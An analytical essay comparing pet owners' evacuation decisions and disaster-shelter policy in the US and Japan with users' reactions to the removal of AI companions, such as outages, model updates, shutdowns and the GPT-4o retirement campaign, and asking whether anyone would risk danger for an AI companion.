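A year after the Act, FEMA's *Eligible Costs Related to Pet Evacuations and Sheltering* (2007) set out what the agency would reimburse. It covered building rent, crates, carriers, food, emergency veterinary care, vehicles to bring pets from agreed pickup points, and a tracking system to reunite animals with their owners. Only state and local governments could claim, so a charity had to work on behalf of one and be reimbursed through it. The policy counted dogs, cats, birds, rabbits, rodents and turtles as household pets, but not snakes, fish, horses or farm animals.

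The rules have since become more generous. FEMA's *PAPPG v5* (2025), its current guide to disaster funding, also lists leashes. According to a footnote, the definition of a household pet limits only what FEMA will fund, not which animals a community may shelter. Owners also no longer have to be in a public shelter for FEMA to fund shelter for their pets, a change the National Mass Care Strategy highlights. This could help someone who can stay with a relative but cannot bring a large dog.

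The funding addresses some obstacles better than others. In the Yuba County flood, a missing cat carrier was a problem before the owner left home. FEMA's list covers carriers as shelter supplies, but a carrier at the shelter doesn't help someone who can't get the cat out of the house. Handing out carriers in advance, or from the vehicles that collect people, would deal with the problem more directly.

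Communities also differ in how close they keep pets to their owners. During Hurricane Frances in 2004, Seminole County in Florida housed people in a high school cafeteria and pets in a hall, where owners fed them and cleaned up after them. During Harvey in 2017, a reception centre in San Antonio sent pets to the city's animal shelter, after staff gave each pet and its owner identity numbers so they could be reunited. Separate housing addresses the Red Cross's objections behind its ban in 2005, which were bites, fleas and hygiene. But it leaves owners with some of the fear the policy is supposed to remove. One couple from Corpus Christi chose to pay for a hotel when they learned their dog would sleep somewhere else. "This isn't a dog. This is a child," the husband told a local newspaper.

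Shelters often set conditions too, and may ask owners to bring proof of vaccination, a licence, a crate and food. Heath and Linnabary suggest requiring a family member to stay in the shelter as long as the animal does, or having owners agree to give up an animal if they leave without it and do not return. Such rules protect shelters from being left with abandoned pets, but an owner who has to go back to work may see them as a new risk of losing the dog.

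The cheapest measure is to advise people early to take their animals with them. Owners have to do this because no plausible public service could collect most of a city's pets. Covey's county, near Portland, Oregon, has an estimated 175,000 dogs and 115,000 cats, and he has about 20 full-time staff, or one for every 14,500 animals. After Katrina, animal rescue groups ran the largest animal shelter operation in US history at an equestrian centre west of New Orleans, but it ran out of room. Within a few weeks the teams had switched to leaving food and water for animals where they found them.

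### Accompanied evacuation in Japan

Japan reached a similar policy after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. *Effect of Pets on Human Behavior and Stress in Disaster* (Tanaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 65 of the 2,151 evacuation shelters in the three worst-hit prefectures, or 3%, were pet-friendly. Some shelters took animals at first and stopped when other evacuees complained. Others made owners leave their pets outside, where some froze to death or drowned. Many owners slept in their cars instead, where sitting still for long periods can cause blood clots in the legs. The researchers recorded one such case in Miyagi prefecture, either a death or a serious illness, as a casualty. Some people stayed in wrecked houses or went back too early to save an animal.

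In 2013 Japan's Ministry of the Environment issued a guideline based on *doko hinan*, or "accompanied evacuation". In an English leaflet, the ministry tells owners that officials expect them to leave with their pets and gives practical advice, such as taping a carrier shut so that it does not open on the way.

Accompanied evacuation covers only the journey to the shelter. The City of Hiroshima's *Evacuating with Pets in an Emergency* warns residents that it does not mean living in the same space as the animal once there. This distinction has caused trouble in later disasters. When earthquakes struck Kumamoto in 2016, the guideline was better known and many people brought their pets, but The Japan Times (2021) reports that shelters turned some of them away and they had to stay in their cars. Japan's Ministry of the Environment revised the guideline in 2018. In its summary of a further draft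 revision, the ministry acknowledges that there was again confusion over pets in shelters after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024. The draft has more on cooperation between animal and disaster departments and gives examples of how to house pets. The public could comment on it until 26 June 2026.

The ministry faces a difficult compromise because people without pets have to live in the shelters too. In 2015, Tanaka and colleagues surveyed 216 people in Sendai who lived through the 2011 disaster. Among those without pets, 72.5% agreed that pets should evacuate with their owners, but only 45.6% agreed that the animals should stay in the same room. Among owners, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. The researchers recruited respondents at an animal welfare event, which probably drew few people who dislike animals, so opposition to sharing a room may well be stronger in the general population.

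In its slides on evacuating with pets, Japan's Ministry of the Environment says officials should deal with pets for the sake of disaster survivors, including people who will not or cannot leave because of an animal, rather than for animal welfare. Shays made the same case to Congress when he called the American bill a matter of public safety.

Both countries try to change the owner's situation rather than the bond with the animal. In the choice model, a guaranteed place for the dog lowers separation risk, s, and free transport lowers the ordinary cost of leaving, C, while the value of the bond, B, stays the same. Heath and Linnabary argue that emergency managers can also use the bond to encourage owners to behave safely. A campaign to make people care less about their pets would be slow and might backfire, because weakly attached owners in the Wisconsin and Yuba evacuations were more likely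 to leave an animal behind, and many people in Wisconsin later tried to fetch theirs.

### Did owners leave more readily?

Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in September 2008, gave researchers an early chance to study evacuation under the Act. They posted a questionnaire to pet owners in areas under a mandatory evacuation order and received 120 valid replies. According to Faunalytics' summary, owners with a stronger commitment to their pets were still less likely to leave, as research from before the Act would suggest. The study therefore found no detectable effect of the law. This reasoning is sound enough, because the strength of the bond should have stopped mattering if owners had felt sure of keeping their animals.

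But the study cannot show that the Act failed. It surveyed only pet owners after the Act, with no comparison group from the same area before the Act and none without pets. FEMA had published its reimbursement rules less than a year before the storm, and many owners may not have known that anything had changed. The owners also rated their commitment after the hurricane, and staying through it with a dog might well have raised their scores.

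The survey by Hunt and colleagues after Hurricane Irene in 2011 seems more encouraging at first. It covered 90 pet owners and 27 people without pets, all from areas under mandatory evacuation orders. Among the owners, 39 (43%) stayed, compared with 10 (37%) of those without pets, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that the Act and the publicity around Katrina had helped.

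The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +27 percentage points, so owners could have been much more likely to stay than other people, or somewhat less likely. The gap was 6 points in Irene and 4.6 points in the Yuba County flood, which happened nearly ten years before the Act. Neither gap was statistically significant. A study would need about 1,100 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in Yuba.

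The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited people through channels including vets' offices, pet-related Facebook pages, travel message boards, random phone calls and a railway station. Half of the respondents had household incomes above $75,000, and 96% were white. Only 6% of those who evacuated, about four people, went to a public shelter, while 71% stayed with friends or family. So few shelter users provide almost no evidence about whether pet-friendly shelters work. These shelters matter most to people without a car or someone to stay with, and the sample included few of them.

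Of the 39 owners who stayed, 20 said that pet-related factors, such as transport, cost or the lack of a place for the animal, had influenced them to a great degree. Owners also cited guarding their property (26) and thinking the storm was not threatening (23). By a stricter count, 23% named pets among the main causes. Some owners stayed because they did not know where they could take a pet, although local officials had often stocked crates, bowls and food. The shelter could not lower these owners' risk of separation from their pets because they had not heard of it.

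People with several cats found evacuation especially hard. One participant had spent ten hours in traffic and ferry queues with three howling cats and said they would not evacuate again. Shelter policy does little to make such a journey easier, and the prospect of repeating it is a practical reason to stay the next time.

A stronger test would compare similar counties, some that opened pet shelters and some that did not. In each group, it would measure how many pet owners and other households stayed behind before and after the shelters opened. Suppose that in the counties with new shelters, the share of pet owners who stayed fell from 21% to 15%, while the share of other households fell from 16% to 14%. The 2-point fall among other households would probably reflect a more frightening storm or better warnings, so the shelters might explain the other 4 points of the fall among pet owners. If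 the same calculation gave a result near zero in the counties without new shelters, the evidence that shelters helped would be fairly convincing. The Ike and Irene surveys have neither the earlier measurements nor the comparison between counties.

### Houston in 2017 and Los Angeles in 2025

When Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in August 2017, a shelter's ban on pets put people at risk. As heavy rain fell, a television station showed evacuees sitting outside the George R. Brown Convention Center, which had space for them but did not allow their pets. The policy changed within a day, after Ed Emmett, the county's top elected official, made clear that animals were welcome. Emmett said he remembered the people in Katrina who had decided, "Well, never mind, we'll just stay outside."

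These evacuees' choice shows that some people would rather sit in a storm than part with an animal, and they came inside once they no longer had to choose. Because they had already left home, it does not show that the ban kept anyone in a flooded house. The broadcast may also have influenced owners watching at home, who would have had good reason to think that the shelter would refuse a dog.

Other parts of the response went better than in 2005. Lisa Eicher, who lived north of Houston, warned the firefighters at her door that her family included two children with Down syndrome, a pig and a three-legged dog. "Sounds good," one replied, and the firefighters helped the whole family and both animals out. Animal charities flew dogs and cats from Texas shelters to other states to make room for evacuees' pets. But Brulliard found that some emergency shelters and hotels still turned pets away eleven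 years after the Act.

The Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025 exposed a different gap. The fires moved quickly, and some people left without their animals. Officials locked down the affected areas once everyone was out, and animal rescue teams struggled to get in for a time, according to Cesar Perea, who manages rescues for an animal welfare charity. Perea argues that rescuing the remaining animals should be the next phase of an evacuation once people are safe. This would help owners who were at work when the order came and give them less reason to go back by themselves. After Katrina, in September 2005, Nita Hemeter slipped past a roadblock into New Orleans to rescue her dog and cat. Her son had left them at home with food and water, expecting to be back within a few days.

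## What users do when an AI companion is taken away

The evidence on pets comes from real evacuations, and the nearest equivalent for AI companions is removal, which happens often. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 removals on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The list excludes outages and was not meant to be exhaustive. Many of these removals are natural experiments, meaning that they affected many people on a known date without a researcher arranging them, so researchers can compare what users wrote before and after.

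A pet owner under an evacuation order can stay and keep the animal at some risk, but users have no such choice when a company switches off their AI companion. Removals can therefore show how much the loss hurts and what people do to reverse it. In the choice model, this is evidence about B, the value of the bond, but much weaker evidence about how people would weigh B against their own safety.

### Outages

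The shortest removals are outages, in which a service stops working and later comes back unchanged. When the companion app Character.AI went down on 10 June, the UK AI Security Institute counted posts on the app's Reddit forum, which had about 2.5 million members. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, and during the outage it received more than 30 times as many.

The thirtyfold rise is real, but it comes from one outage and measures traffic, not feelings. When any popular app stops working, people go online to ask whether it is down for everyone. Even if each post came from a different person, 1,000 posts would represent one member in 2,500.

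The Institute found "large numbers" of posts in which users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which it treats as symptoms of withdrawal. Users also mentioned disturbed sleep and neglected responsibilities, and asked one another for support. The Institute gives no count of these posts, and the symptoms are self-reported. A short outage is unlikely to make people neglect their responsibilities, so some of these posts may describe what happened while users had the app rather than while it was down.

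In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts on the same forum by users who appeared from their own words to be 13 to 17 years old. The teenagers described strong attachment, withdrawal, and relapse after quitting. The researchers had searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so the posts can't show how common these experiences are. Some of the teenagers used the app less or quit because new restrictions made it frustrating, so taking away part of a companion can evidently weaken reliance as well as cause distress.

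### Updates

The changes from an update can last much longer than an outage, and the app still opens as usual. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues examined two updates. According to Boles, they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

The first update came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but adult subscribers in other countries also lost the feature, without warning. Some took the companion's new coldness as a romantic rejection. The second came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a change it had advertised beforehand. Users found the new model less warm and less flattering.

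The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these percentages measure language rather than diagnoses.

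The larger rise at Replika fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the two cases differ in other ways. Replika gave no notice. Many people on a ChatGPT forum use the product for work and may have cared little about its manner. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, so the change was partly reversed for most of the 30 days after the update. Without that reversal, the rise on the ChatGPT forum might have been larger.

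D3, a research institute at Harvard, describes another study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. This doesn't show how an AI companion compares with a dog or a cat, which is the comparison that matters most here. It does suggest that some users have a bond as strong as the ones that lead people to take risks for each other.

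People regularly discuss updates in forums about AI companions. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 16.73% of the discussion was about coping with model updates and loss. For *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn read 500 randomly chosen posts from five forums. Of these, 50 (10%) were about an event that had ended or disrupted a relationship with an AI, including endings the user had chosen.

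The researchers then read about 800 posts more closely to see how people responded. Users who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion by pasting in old conversations, rewriting its instructions or asking other users for help. One user kept archives of letters and memories and fed them to the new version, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

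This recalls the chemical spill in Weyauwega, where four in five households that had left a pet behind later tried to rescue it. They had good reason to think the animal was still alive in the house. A user who believes the real companion is trapped behind a new safety filter may feel a similar urge to rescue it. The resemblance is only an inference, and a failed repair takes up an evening rather than requiring a trip into a contaminated town. If it holds, an ambiguous removal could keep people trying to get their companion back for longer than a clear ending would.

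Other users moved the companion to a rival service by copying over character descriptions, chat logs and summaries, and spoke of transferring its "essence". "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote. Another had managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Google's Gemini. Users who believe this works have less reason to fear that any one company's decisions will take their companion away.

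Some people stop using the chatbot altogether. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a period of isolation and stress. When an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, despite knowing that it was not human. The user grieved and then gave it up.

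### Shutdowns

When a company closes a companion app, its users have no companion left to repair. Soulmate closed later in 2023, with about a week's notice and no help moving to another service. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure and published the results in 2024. According to Do and colleagues, most of the 58 experienced a complex emotional loss, which they often called a death, literally or metaphorically. Many tried to recreate the companion elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that users held digital funerals.

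What people did next depended partly on what they thought the companion was, a point that *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws from Banks's study. Users who thought of the companion as an idea or a set of data could try to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate grieved for something they could not get back. With 58 volunteers, the study can show that these reactions exist, but not how many of Soulmate's users had them. Newer models can also imitate an old companion's manner far better than those available in 2023.

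Owning the hardware can do little to protect users from losing a companion, as the Moxie robot shows. Embodied sold Moxie for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. When a funding round collapsed, the company announced that it would close. The robots depended on its servers, so a family could have rescued Moxie from a house fire and still lost it when the company closed. A case study cited by Do and colleagues found that the closure placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families. Embodied did release OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers.

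### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented removal is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which took two attempts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default model, and most users lose GPT-4o |
| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers |
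| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive or emotional conversations may switch to another model, whichever one the user has chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ordinary ChatGPT accounts |
| 17 February 2026 | Outside developers lose access to the latest version |
| 3 April 2026 | The last business customers lose GPT-4o in their custom chatbots |

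GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration. Within hours, users began protesting on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected the 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made with that tag from 6 to 14 August 2025.

About 27% of the posts (402) expressed attachment to the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort. Another user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% (192) expressed practical dependence, for example because the user had built GPT-4o into their creative work, and 93 posts expressed both. Well over half of the posts received none of Lai's codes, so even among people campaigning for the model, most posts did not explicitly describe a relationship. Some of the people who wrote those posts may still have had one, since a slogan is too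 short to explain much.

Lai also suggests that private disappointment turned into a public campaign because users had lost the ability to choose. Before the update, subscribers could pick a model from a menu. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one complained. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made a claim about users' rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship.

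This result rests on a small number of posts. Most of the difference comes from 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made a claim about rights. Such claims were no more common in the 41 posts with milder but still explicit wording than elsewhere. A person who writes that a change was "forced" on them is probably already thinking about rights, so the pattern can't show that leaving the menu in place would have prevented the protest. That is still plausible, because users who could have kept choosing GPT-4o would have had much less to protest about.

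OpenAI reversed the decision within days. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some Plus and Pro subscribers had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Users therefore had reason to think protest worked. They also had to pay for a subscription to keep the model, although a subscription includes many other things.

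OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. The company gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates demand, because most users were not paying subscribers and could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT on a given day.

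The protest was larger this time. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, about 31% mentioned the way it wrote and responded, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could count towards two categories.

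Campaigners called on OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, and asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%. They asked for a lasting way to preserve or run old models, such as publishing GPT-4o for download, in only 3.5%, and for compensation or another remedy in 1.1%. These figures are approximate because Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and had checked its work against a human's only for reasons, not demands, in a sample of 200.

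Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about moving to another model or service, and Lai had found few such stories in the first week. Lai attributes this to users thinking of the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so that another service could not offer the same one. That may well be true of Rui's user, but anyone who had happily moved a companion to Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Plenty of users did try to move their companions, as the posts about transferring an "essence" on the companion forums show.

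OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice. The first time, it didn't give adequate notice, and it partly reversed the removal after a brief protest. The second time, it gave notice, but the protest was larger and lasted longer. Notice gives people time to organise as well as to say goodbye, and six months of campaigning had already brought these users together.

### Bans for users' protection

Some companies remove companions because regulators, plaintiffs or their own safety staff think the relationship is harmful. Safety or regulatory pressure was a reason for 15 of the 30 removals that Do and colleagues list. In October 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban but report that several users described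 the experience as "absolute hell".

The largest such removal took place in China. New rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and two of the country's biggest chatbots dropped their companion features that day. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companions immediately. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them on 15 October. The two apps do not share servers, and users suspected that the move would change their characters.

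Doubao had more than 8 million of these custom characters in May 2024. Its monthly users grew from 26 million then to 382 million by June 2026. No newer count of the characters is available, and some people had made several, but the removal must have affected a great many users.

One user, Li, was a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming whose companion was Scaramouche, a video game character. She had talked to him for two years, sometimes for more than five hours a day, and credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. When she walked home late from the laboratory, she imagined him beside her. She told Sixth Tone that she understood the company's business and legal position but not the bluntness of the shutdown, which felt to her like a breakup.

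Another user, Chen, had built a companion in November 2025 to resemble her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the companion had exchanged more than 35,000 messages by the time of the shutdown, or roughly 140 a day. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. Even so, she tried to keep him by joining a group that campaigned for users' rights, moving her data to Maoxiang, and paying for a new version on a third platform. Neither replacement felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

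Chen's case is the clearest evidence of someone spending money to recover a companion. It also shows that a person can recognise a harmful dependence and still fight to keep it. Regulators who expect users to be grateful may be disappointed. Even so, a few months of grief could be better for Chen than several more years of talking to an imitation of her former boyfriend. Neither she nor Li can represent millions of users, because journalists look for people with a story to tell.

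Both of these women used Doubao. A comparison with Qwen's users would be valuable because the same rules took effect for both services on the same day, but only Doubao offered a migration period. If Qwen's users were more distressed, the lack of a migration period would be a likely reason, provided the two groups had been similarly attached beforehand.

### Do notice and support help?

Do and colleagues tried to answer that question by comparing removals across platforms. They had enough data for 19 of their 30 events, with about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums. For each event, they covered the 90 days before and the 14 days after. They used software to classify every post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

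The researchers then estimated how far each measure jumped on the day of the removal, compared with where it would otherwise have been. In simplified form, their model is

y = a + bt + cx + D(θ + ψt)

Here y is the level of, for example, anxious language on day t, with the removal on day 0. The forum's usual level is a, and b is its existing trend. The term cx adjusts for changes on three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, in case other news was upsetting people. D is 0 before the removal and 1 afterwards, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend.

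For a typical removal, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are modest. If 2% of a forum's posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for the 11.5% estimate runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Stress eased slightly in the days that followed.

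The type of removal made a larger difference. When an event took away something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or intimate conversation, the jump in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger (interval 10% to 91%) than when an event only made the service worse or less convenient. The jump in loneliness was 35% larger.

Practical support also seemed to help. Only eight of the 30 removals came with any, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or a farewell. Without it, the increase in the odds of lonely language was 49% larger, though the interval is wide, from 7% to 108%. Companies that offer support may also treat their users better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

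Advance notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, although depressive language rose faster afterwards when the company had not explained the change properly. Notice had a clearer benefit in a separate experiment that Do and colleagues cite, where people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than those whose conversation stopped suddenly. The effect was strongest among the most attached. An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning much better than a comparison of 19 very different events can, but the end of a session is a far smaller loss than that of a companion of two years.

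Both the choice of events and the software could exaggerate the harm. Removals that did not cut off access completely were included only if there was already evidence that users disliked them. The software analyzes short sequences of words and was trained to recognize suicidal language using a support forum. It might misclassify "they killed her" or "I want her back or I'm done" as a risk to the writer's own life. Grief-related language was also more positive after the removals that most interrupted the relationship, which seems odd. People may have been writing fondly about what they had lost, but the researchers do not establish that.

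### From distress to danger

People who post on a companion forum or join a campaign are probably among the most attached users. Users who lost GPT-4o and did not mind do not appear in Lai's collection or Wu's. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. If 100,000 people had been using GPT-4o on a given day, the campaigners would have equaled about 6% of that number. People also write public posts for an audience, and campaigners have good reason to describe a loss in the strongest terms.

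De Freitas told Boles that he expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user. He suspects that both their circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and the design of the apps play a part. But some of the people who suffer most may be too ashamed or too unwell to post, which would bias the posts in the other direction.

Self-selection is less of a problem for showing that users react at all. Users have grieved, protested and tried to rebuild companions on several platforms, in at least two countries and over more than three years. There is less evidence about payment. Chen paid for a replacement, and some subscribers presumably kept paying OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, but none of these studies measured how much people spent.

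None of these studies reports a user who accepted physical danger to keep or recover a companion. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because none of the researchers looked for it and a removal seldom gives anyone the opportunity. Companies should take the rise in suicidal language seriously even though the estimate is uncertain, but suicide would be a harm that follows the loss. A person who stays in a burning town for a companion is taking a risk to prevent the loss, and someone could be capable of one of these responses but not the other.

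A better study would recruit users before a planned removal, just as one study of low-income mothers happened to recruit them before Hurricane Katrina. It would draw users at random from everyone who used the model, measure their attachment before the removal, and include similar people whose model was not about to change. Afterwards it would ask how people felt, how much money they spent, how much sleep or work they missed, and whether they put off anything important, such as a medical appointment or a journey. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement 15 days ahead, which left barely enough time to recruit anyone. A company could make such a study possible by telling researchers a few months earlier.

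## Would people stay in a fire or flood for an AI companion?

No documented case has surfaced in English or Japanese of anyone refusing to evacuate, or going back into a danger zone, for an AI companion or a companion robot. Such cases are easy to find for pets. *The Bonds Between People and Animals* (Inside Climate News) describes two men who stayed in Mexico Beach, Florida, when Hurricane Michael brought a 15-foot storm surge in October 2018. As the house filled with water, Hal Summers carried his cat to a raised outdoor bathroom, where a 73-year-old neighbour joined him with two dogs.

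The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that people never stay behind for an AI companion. Disaster surveys include questions about pets but not chatbots, and a person who stays at home with a phone looks like anyone else who stays. The numbers would also be small. If 2% of adults had a strong bond with an AI, and the bond kept one in 50 of them at home, that would be 40 people in an evacuation of 100,000 adults. A survey of 400 adults, about the size of the Yuba County study, would most likely include none of them.

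### The nearest cases

Soldiers have taken great risks for machines that cannot hold a conversation. In Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, describes a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Some teams awarded their robots Purple Hearts, and one robot had a military funeral. The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed bomb-disposal soldiers, one of whom put a sign reading "why me" on his robot after an explosion finally destroyed it, according to University of Washington Magazine.

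Singer's story is second-hand, and the soldier had a practical reason to run, since the robot could keep him away from the next bomb. But the story suggests that people may accept serious danger for a machine without thinking of it as a person.

A lawsuit describes a man's apparent attempt to rescue his AI companion. Fortune (2026) reports that Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, spoke to a voice version of Google's Gemini as his "AI wife". According to the suit, he came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He went there in tactical gear, armed with knives, to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later.

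These are allegations about a man who by then seems to have lost touch with reality. His family's lawyer blames the chatbot for sending him on the mission. Even so, the case shows how a false belief about where a companion is can put someone in danger. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so nothing that happened in that warehouse could have freed or harmed it.

### A companion on a phone

A house fire should carry almost no risk of separating a user from a companion that runs on a company's server. In the choice model, a person leaves if pL > C + sB. With the values used earlier for a dog owner (pL = 10 and C = 3), a user stays only if sB is more than 7. If the user puts separation risk (s) at 0.01, the bond (B) would have to be worth more than 700, seven times the weight they give to serious harm to themselves. A user who loves a companion as much as that owner loves the dog has a B of 50,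 so C + sB is 3.5 and the user leaves.

A user might go back upstairs for the phone they need to reach their companion. So would many people without a companion, because a phone also holds maps, warnings and a way to reach relatives. People even stop for less important belongings. Videos of airliner evacuations often show passengers on the slides with their bags, although crews tell them to leave everything behind. Turning back for a minute can be fatal in a burning building but hardly matters in a flood with a day's notice. In either case, an observer could not tell whether someone went back for the companion or for something else on the phone.

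Separation risk depends on what users believe, though, and some are unsure what their companion needs to survive. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the AI if they could no longer talk to it. The user had read conflicting claims about whether deleting the account would erase it, and was "not even chancing it". They hoped the AI would not "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever". This user was thinking about their own absence, not a fire, but someone equally unsure might think that a companion burns with the phone, or that it will be lonely if they are offline for a week. Correcting such a belief is much easier than reassuring an owner whose dog is in the house.

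Knox and colleagues also point out that no industry standards exist for moving a companion's data to another company's platform. That matters when a company closes, but an evacuee doesn't need to change companies, because they can open the same app at a relative's house.

### A robot or computer with the only copy

The model's result is very different when the only copy of a companion is on a computer at home. The table shows how strong the bond would have to be for the user to stay, with pL and C unchanged.

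| Situation | Separation risk, s | The user stays if B is above |
|---|---|---|
| The companion is on a server and the user has a phone | 0.01 | 700 |
| The user can put the home computer in the car | 0.05 | 140 |
| The user would have to leave the home computer behind | 0.8 | 8.75 |

In the last row, even a bond a fifth as strong as the dog owner's would be enough to make someone stay. But people with time to pack will rarely be in that position, because a computer is easier to move than most pets, which may hide. The computer's owner can also copy the files to a memory stick before the fire season starts.

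Companion robots are slightly more awkward to evacuate. LOVOT is a wheeled Japanese robot that its maker markets as an alternative to a pet. In LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions before purchase*, the company says that owners who have lived with pets find that having the robot is like living with an animal. LOVOT's start guide (2023) gives its weight as about 4.3 kg, roughly the same as a cat. It runs for 30 to 45 minutes between charges, and owners may charge it only on its 4 kg "nest" or another device that the company specifies. An owner can carry the robot out under one arm, but to keep it running in a shelter, they must also bring a charger and find a socket.

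Fullerton (2026) reports in *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* that RealDoll's next robots will cost around $22,000 and share their memory with an app. An owner who fled without the robot would lose a lot of money but could keep the memories. Whether that is any comfort depends on what the owner thinks the companion is. Some users of the Soulmate app believed that their companion existed only there, and an owner might feel the same about a robot's body. A backup would hardly lower separation risk for that person.

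Owners are in the worst position if the evacuation order comes while they are at work and the robot is at home. The robot's weight no longer matters, because the owner must first get home, like the man who spent nearly two hours driving back for his cat in the Marshall Fire. Animal rescue teams may eventually go in for a cat, but no public service is likely to fetch a robot. It is therefore more realistic to worry here that owners will go back into the evacuated area than that they will refuse to leave.

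People do risk their lives for property. DW describes a man named Egan who stayed with his partner to defend their home from a wildfire with a pump and hose. When the house caught fire and the heat became too much, he had to shelter in a neighbour's more fireproof home. He had planned for this and thought he could save the house, which was worth far more than any robot. Still, nobody thinks a house has feelings, so a person could stay for a machine without believing it has feelings.

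### When the power or the network fails

A storm can also cut a user off from a companion that is safe on a server. This loss is temporary, and the question is whether leaving makes it more likely. Hurricane Maria knocked out about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites in September 2017. If every mast in the area fails, staying at home doesn't keep the companion available, so s is zero. If the house loses power while a town inland still has it, s is negative, and the companion is a reason to go. A house can lose power before an evacuation order. For example, California's utilities sometimes cut the power when high winds make a wildfire likely.

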